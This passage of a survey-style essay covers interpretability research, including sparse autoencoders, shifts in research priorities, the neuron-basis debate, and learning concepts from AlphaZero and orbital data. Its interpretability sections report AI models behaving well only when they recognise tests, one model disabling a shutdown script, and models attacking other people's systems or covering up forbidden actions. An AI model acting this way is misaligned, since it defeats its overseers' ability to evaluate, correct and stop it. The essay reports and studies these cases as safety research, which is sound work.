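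where z contains the strength of each feature, each column of D is one feature's direction, and â is the reconstruction of a. The number of features is usually much larger than the number of neurons. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise

|a − â|² + λ·(sum of the strengths in z)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second favours explanations that use few features, and the researcher chooses λ to set the balance.

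Early results were encouraging. In 2023 Anthropic researchers used a 14-point scale to score how well a person could interpret neurons and features from a small language model. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form a hypothesis, while the median feature scored 12. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reported experiments in which people found similar features in image networks easier to interpret than neurons, particularly in deep layers.

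A readable feature may not be one that the network uses. In the example above, an autoencoder with the correct three directions describes a picture of a car and a dog with two features of strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If it adds a fourth feature pointing at (0.5, 0.87), it can describe the same picture with one feature, and the penalty falls to λ. If cars and dogs appear together often enough, training will favour the extra feature, although the network has no separate concept for the pair. A low loss therefore doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found the network's own concepts.

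### Why Google DeepMind's team changed direction

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In December 2025 it announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering and would work on problems where it could measure progress. Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. The team had reduced the error but couldn't interpret what remained, and nobody knew how low the error had to be before people could rely on the features.

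The team learned more by using autoencoders for specific tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than one built from raw activations, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. They were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether the model knows facts about a particular person or place. Nanda and colleagues concluded that researchers who already know what they are looking for should usually collect suitable examples and study those directly.

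A few months earlier, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had called himself a convert to probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations. He was speaking in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The interviewer, Wiblin, summarised Nanda's view: the most ambitious vision for the field was "probably dead".

The team's main example of a better approach came from Anthropic. Before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with recognising a test, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Autoencoder features worked no better for this than the simpler direction. The experiment didn't produce a detailed circuit, but because it intervened on the model's internal state, it is good evidence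 that the perfect score depended partly on the model recognising that it was in a test.

Some questions don't require looking inside the network. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. They read its written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. This explanation meets the same standard as the one for Dallas because it correctly predicted the effect of a change, though here the change was to the prompt.

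They also gave reasons unrelated to autoencoders. AI was advancing quickly, and they thought systems as capable as people might arrive fairly soon, but near-complete reverse engineering seemed far off. Partial understanding had already been useful. They didn't rule out that the more ambitious work would succeed with more time, but they thought the field was investing too much in it.

### Neurons reconsidered

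Less than a year later, in October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had co-written *Zoom In*, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had abandoned neurons by mistake. He re-examined the evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, including the car circuit, the only example of its kind in *Zoom In*. He found that no later neuron read the combination of dog neurons that had supposedly encoded the car, and attributed the circuit's connections to ordinary generalisation. The neuron for cats and cars had a similar explanation. It responds to a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

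Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also retrained InceptionV1 with an improved design but the same size and data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Cammarata then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Superposition predicts that a smaller network will pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata reports that neurons in the smaller networks instead covered broader concepts. For example, a smaller network had a neuron for all cars, where a larger one had separate neurons for different kinds. This experiment is better evidence than rereading old examples, because the two theories predict different results.

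Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are hard to explain. Many neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one concept and expanded to related ones. For example, one that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the theory a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what someone counts as one job. This is a serious weakness, because a generous reader can find a connection between almost any two things.

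In Goodfire's second study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model, then tested the descriptions by making predictions from them. Given only a description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test was fairly easy, because a vague description such as "about geography" would often be enough. A harder test was to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token and put the predicted values into the network in place of the real ones. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off, so the descriptions were informative but missed a good deal. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons do mix concepts.

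Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying what neurons contribute to the output. They describe a neuron in a Llama model that is active for text about a password-cracking tool and for text about the Gospels. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to write "John", which is the name of the fourth Gospel's author and part of the tool's name, John the Ripper. The neuron looks polysemantic only if its effect on the output is ignored. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

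Shone and Dunlap read a neuron's contribution with the J-lens, a method that estimates which words an internal state represents by averaging its effects over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that noise at some positions corrupts this average, so individual readings can be wrong. Shone and Dunlap also checked their conclusions by switching neurons off. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact.

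Superposition may still happen despite these findings. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks language models compress concepts in this way in the residual stream, the shared list of numbers that each layer reads from and writes to. She doesn't expect it in the neurons, partly because interference would make their calculations too noisy. Neurons also aren't the most readable units in every network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, the image classifier that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, combinations of neurons gave more complete and understandable explanations than single neurons. This is compatible with Cammarata's view that later designs made networks more readable, since AlexNet is an old design.

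### Readable neurons in an unreadable number

Even if every neuron has a clear role, a person may be unable to follow what they do together. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that a few strong activations do most of the work. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models needed per token to stay within the same limit. The smallest and largest models in Google's Gemma 3 family gave these results:

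| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 270 million | 27 billion |
| Share of neurons needed | 37.9% | 21.5% |
| Neurons needed per token | About 14,000 | About 286,000 |

The larger model needs a smaller share of its neurons but about twenty times as many in total. The original figure of 7.8% also understated the share of active neurons that Tigges and colleagues' model kept, because it excluded a block of neurons that processes every token, which they had left intact. Counting that block, the model kept about 18%.

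In Lipton's terms, a network can be decomposable, because each part has a meaning, but not simulatable, because nobody can work through 286,000 neurons for each token. Arora and colleagues' results show that a circuit for one task can be much smaller. It is small because the researcher chooses a task first, and most of the neurons may be irrelevant to that task.

Some researchers doubt that the neuron findings change much. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. That figure and Cammarata's 90% don't necessarily conflict. Cammarata counts neurons that have a recognisable main job, and someone could label nearly all of them without being able to explain how the model plans an essay or why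 it misleads a user.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Ten days after Shone and Dunlap published their results, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of direction like Google DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how the components interact. The team had found this difficult, and would now concentrate on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

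One reason was that some models had attacked other people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators wanted to know what had driven those decisions, a narrower and more urgent question than how the whole network works. Another reason was that a model's written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people who only read what it writes may miss more of what it computes.

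The team had also made progress in translating activations directly into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns activations into a text description, and the other reconstructs the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. In tests on Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognised that it was being evaluated but had not said so, and the researchers confirmed these cases by other methods.

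They needed that confirmation because the training does not explicitly reward a description for being true. It would reward a false description just as much if it helped the second copy recover the activations. Lindsey accepts that such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard, although Anthropic uses some of them in its monitoring. Like a fluent post hoc explanation, such a description can suggest what a model is computing, but an intervention or another independent test has to confirm it.

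### Whether partial understanding is enough

The argument for partial understanding is that people usually have particular questions. To find out whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well only because it recognised tests, researchers needed one direction in its activations, not a map of the network. Concrete tasks also make it harder for researchers to fool themselves. Nanda and colleagues recommend an exercise in which one group trains a hidden goal into a model and another tries to discover it. The second group either finds the goal or doesn't, whereas researchers can be satisfied with an elegant circuit diagram that is wrong.

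Researchers have begun to apply such tests to neurons as well. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were more useful for studying models trained to forget dangerous information. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the information rather than remove it, a difference that people could easily miss if they only asked the model questions.

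Critics of the change in direction think measurable tasks will crowd out understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers who have to outperform simpler methods will keep whatever performs best, whether or not it explains anything. Its example is translating activations into text, where nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given sentence. A commenter on the post by Nanda and colleagues doubted that Newton or Darwin could have justified their work by the results they expected within ten years. Nanda and colleagues agree that open-ended research sometimes produces the most important discoveries and that some people should pursue it, but they think it already attracts too many researchers because many of them enjoy it most.

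The strongest argument for explaining a network completely is that doing so could reveal problems nobody has thought of. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that Anthropic researchers hoped in 2021 that reverse engineering would help people anticipate the safety problems of models that did not yet exist. Researchers can prove that a network does something by finding the circuit responsible, but to prove that it never does something, they have to account for everything that could make it happen. If 3% of a model's neurons remain unexplained, the behaviour could depend on them. It could also depend on an unusual combination of neurons that researchers understand individually.

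Partial understanding therefore seems to be enough to show that a model has a particular fault, and often to find the cause, but not to rule faults out. No one has a complete account of a large language model, so this approach cannot yet rule them out. The hidden-goal exercise has the same limit. Its organisers know what they trained into the model and can tell the investigators whether they missed it, but no one can do that when investigators find nothing in a model that a company is about to release.

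## Learning from models that outperform experts, 2022 to 2026

People who search a model for a bias or a hidden goal know roughly what they are looking for, but they have less guidance about what to look for when the model outperforms every human expert and may have learned something nobody knows. In 2016, for example, the program AlphaGo surprised the Go champion Lee Sedol and the commentators with an exceptionally strong move. Hall and Vold argue in *AI can uncover humanity's unknown unknowns* that people should treat such systems as teachers as well as tools, and study how they win.

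AlphaZero plays strong chess moves without giving reasons for them, so someone has to extract the ideas behind them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, and then tested whether grandmasters could learn the ideas. Chess suits this purpose because centuries of study give a good picture of what people already know, and because a move is easier to check than a new idea in science or medicine.

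### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network gives each possible move a probability and estimates who is winning. A search procedure uses these numbers to explore sequences of moves. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that the network had still learned to encode many concepts that human players use.

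Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and human players don't. They selected positions where the final AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version from earlier in its training preferred different moves. The final version had probably learned to handle these positions late, when it was already very strong. In each position, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero chose with sequences it had explored and rejected. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, and that the activations for the chosen sequence lie further along that direction than those for the rejected ones.

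If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the chosen and rejected sequences, the method looks for the weights v with the smallest total size that satisfy

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t

where v·z means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. For a plan that prevents something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality runs the other way. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy these conditions, so the calculation also has to exclude that solution, for instance by requiring a minimum gap.

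An invented network with three units shows how the comparisons narrow down the concept:

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move, chosen sequence | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| After one move, rejected sequence | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| After two moves, chosen sequence | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| After two moves, rejected sequence | 1 | 2 | 1 |

After one move, the chosen sequence could be better because B is high or because C is low. After two moves, C is higher in the chosen sequence, so only B explains both comparisons. Schut and colleagues used several rejected sequences for each position to rule out as many accidental explanations as possible.

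Many of the resulting directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find the teachable ones, the researchers collected positions that illustrated each concept. As the student, they chose the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained instead on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This filtering removed 97.6% of the candidates.

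The researchers then compared activations from AlphaZero's games with activations from grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if the patterns in AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than those in the grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, 24 passed the teachability test and about 17 passed both tests.

The novelty test is based on human games rather than players' knowledge, so an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could pass it. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty is partly subjective. A new chess concept will usually combine familiar ones, and describing it in words will make it sound familiar.

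### Teaching four grandmasters

The researchers found the concepts hard to name without oversimplifying, so they taught them with puzzles, as chess coaches often do. Each puzzle was a position that illustrated a concept, and the solution was AlphaZero's move. In the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) thank the four players by name: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

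Each grandmaster worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They spent two hours on four puzzles per concept, then an hour studying AlphaZero's preferred sequences for the same puzzles, then two hours on new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers gave no explanation in words and didn't reveal which puzzles shared a concept. They asked the players to write down their thoughts, and counted a correct move as wrong if the reasoning was wrong.

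| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying and 47% afterwards. On one concept, a player went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. In one puzzle for that concept, the player moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved the bishop back to the same square. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later and still have the better position. The player called the idea "clever" after seeing it. Provoking a weakness is an old trick, but players don't normally use it to prepare a queen sacrifice that brings no immediate gain.

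The preprint also describes a failure. One concept involved giving up a pawn for space and active pieces. A grandmaster solved a puzzle of this kind before studying the solutions, but later rejected AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle because the move seemed to let the opponent keep the extra material.

### How much the scores show

The scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If studying made no difference and each change was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time.

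Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Eight gains, three ties and two losses with that average imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The 95% confidence interval would then span at least about 0.2 to 1.5, so some improvement is likely, but its size is very uncertain. With only four puzzles per concept in each round, a few easy ones could also change the result, even though the researchers assigned puzzles to the rounds at random.

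A larger sample would not show whether the players had learned the particular concepts or had only become more willing to look for odd moves in general. Schut and colleagues mention the latter possibility but think it less likely for top players, who routinely look for such moves. They could have tested it by adding new puzzles for concepts that each player had not studied, or by having other grandmasters study random positions from AlphaZero's games. They made the comparison with random positions when the student was a program, but not with grandmasters. Michie's highest criterion for machine learning also requires a comparison with studying the data alone.

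The researchers fairly call the study a proof of concept. It suggests that people can plausibly learn something from the inside of a network that outplays them. The study also avoids a problem found in most scientific uses of a model, a gap between the data and the world like the one that made asthma look protective, because AlphaZero's training games followed the real rules of chess. AlphaZero can still misjudge a position, and the researchers left out puzzles where its evaluation seemed unreliable.

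### Recovering the law of gravitation

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) wanted a result that people could write down, unlike what the grandmasters learned, which nobody could put into words. They used the movements of 31 bodies in the solar system (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained on the first 30 years and tested on the last three.

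They began by training a simulator that gives each body one adjustable number. For every pair of bodies, a neural network takes their relative position and their two numbers and returns a force. The simulator adds up the forces on a body and divides the total by the body's number to get its acceleration. Training adjusts the network and the 31 numbers together, except for the Sun's number, which stays at 1 to set the scale. The simulator's accelerations on the test data had an error of about 0.2%.

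The next step was symbolic regression, a search for a formula that reproduces the network's forces. The program built formulas from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and scored them by how much accuracy they gained for each increase in complexity. It tried more than 100 million. The one with the best score has the same form as Newton's law:

force = G·M1·M2 / r²

M1 and M2 are the two bodies' numbers, which turn out to be their masses. The distance between the bodies is r, and G is a constant that the search also estimated accurately.

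The researchers then replaced the network in the simulator with this formula and estimated the masses again, which reduced the average error from 9.1% to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits more accurately than the network they had derived it from. Craven and Shavlik's trees were usually less accurate than the networks they approximated, but here the preference for simple formulas removed some of the network's errors because the true relationship is simple.

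The masses of Mercury and Venus remained among the hardest to estimate. Dividing the force on body 1 by its mass gives

acceleration of body 1 = G·M2 / r²

so M1 cancels out. A body's mass affects only the movements of its neighbours, and Mercury and Venus have no moons. A model can therefore predict Mercury's orbit very well with a badly wrong value for its mass.

### How much Newton the simulator already contained

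The simulator divided force by mass to get acceleration, which is Newton's second law, and made the forces between two bodies equal and opposite, which is his third. Lemos and colleagues also assumed that bodies act on each other in pairs, that each has one relevant fixed property, and that only relative positions matter. They rotated the data at random during training so that the network would treat all directions alike, and chose coordinates that made the problem easier. How the force depends on the distance and the two masses remained to be discovered.

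The data also incorporated some physics, because they came from a NASA service that calculates positions from a physical model of the solar system. That model includes the law of gravitation and is fitted to observations.

Lemos and colleagues are open about most of these assumptions and argue that nobody can discover a theory without some, just as Newton relied on his laws of motion when he worked out gravitation. But they also describe the result as validating a way to discover unknown laws, which goes further than the evidence. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, object that researchers trying to rediscover a law know what they are looking for. This knowledge can influence the result without their noticing, for instance through how they represent the data. With an unknown law, nobody could be sure which assumptions to build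 in, and a wrong one might lead to a simple and accurate formula that is false.

The formula's main advantage over the network is that people can apply it elsewhere. Lemos and colleagues say it should work at any scale, including for galaxies, whereas the network works only on cases like its training data. Yet 30 years of orbital data can't justify that confidence. Physicists trust Newton's law far beyond the solar system because of centuries of other evidence, which also shows it fails in very strong gravitational fields.

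### Solutions that physicists cannot understand

Krenn and colleagues imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every experiment. They think it would not satisfy scientists, who also want to understand. They use a definition from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, by which scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. Newton's formula for gravity lets scientists recognise roughly what happens when a planet moves further from the Sun, but if they had only a simulator, they would have to run it to find out.

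By this definition, AlphaFold is an oracle, because it does not directly give biologists a theory of how proteins fold. Krenn and colleagues make the same point about a hypothetical program that finds the best material for batteries. The discovery could transform the industry, but it would not count as understanding unless chemists could apply the principle behind it to other materials.

Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins in which Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen, predicts that computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But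 he thinks that new tools, perhaps based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

Krenn and colleagues describe a computer search for new quantum experiments that found a design with far more entanglement, a link between particles, than anyone had expected. The researchers studied the design, worked out the principle and can now apply it without a computer. They had to understand the solution but not the program that found it. Understanding the solution is often easier, since an experimental design may have a few dozen parts, while a neural network can have billions of parameters. The approach doesn't help when the network itself is the solution, as with AlphaFold.

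Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the AlphaZero study, treats the problem as one of teaching. She draws on the zone of proximal development, the range of things a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. A network's concepts may lie outside that zone for most people but within it for the best experts, so she and her colleagues recruited grandmasters for the study. Krenn and colleagues similarly propose that a machine has gained scientific understanding if it can teach that understanding to a human expert.

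It is unclear how far this approach extends beyond chess. According to Newsroom America, Huckins doubts that science has an obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, or that scientists would be content with methods they couldn't fully explain to their colleagues. A physicist has to publish an argument that others can examine, while a grandmaster can win with an idea she can't describe. Science also has no equivalent of AlphaZero to supply the correct answers. If biologists learned to predict protein shapes by studying AlphaFold's examples, they would need laboratory measurements to tell whether they had learned something about proteins or only picked up AlphaFold's mistakes.

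### When prediction is enough

Many people who use a prediction don't need to understand it. A biologist who needs the shape of one protein to design a drug can take it from AlphaFold. Beisbart notes that versions of AlphaFold won a regular competition in predicting protein structures in 2018 and performed astonishingly well in 2020. London made a similar case for using medical treatments that work for unknown reasons.

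Krenn's objection doesn't refute this view, because it concerns the purpose of physics, while the biologist is concerned with one protein. The two positions conflict more directly when someone has to decide how far to trust a prediction. A record of accurate predictions supports the next one if the new case resembles the earlier ones, but it is weak evidence for a prediction about an unusual protein. A theory of folding could indicate in advance where predictions are likely to fail. Without one, biologists have to check by measuring some of the unusual proteins.

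### Certifying a proof and understanding it

Mathematicians can sometimes be certain of a result before anyone understands it. The program Lean checks whether every step of a proof follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on finding shortest routes through a network, comes with Lean files for its main results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra helped develop some of its proofs. A reader who has checked that the formal statement matches the intended theorem can accept the theorem without following the proof, whether a person or a model produced it. Biologists have no equivalent check for AlphaFold's predictions, which they can confirm only by measuring proteins one at a time.

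Certifying that a result is correct does not explain it. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented a new method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. An older method achieved this by making random choices, but whether a method could do so without them had been an open question for decades. A program such as Lean could confirm that a proof of such a result is correct, but that would not tell anyone why the method works.

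Simplifying and clarifying a checked proof helps people see the idea behind it and try that idea on a different problem, even though it makes the proof no more certain. Being able to do this is close to what Krenn and colleagues mean by understanding.
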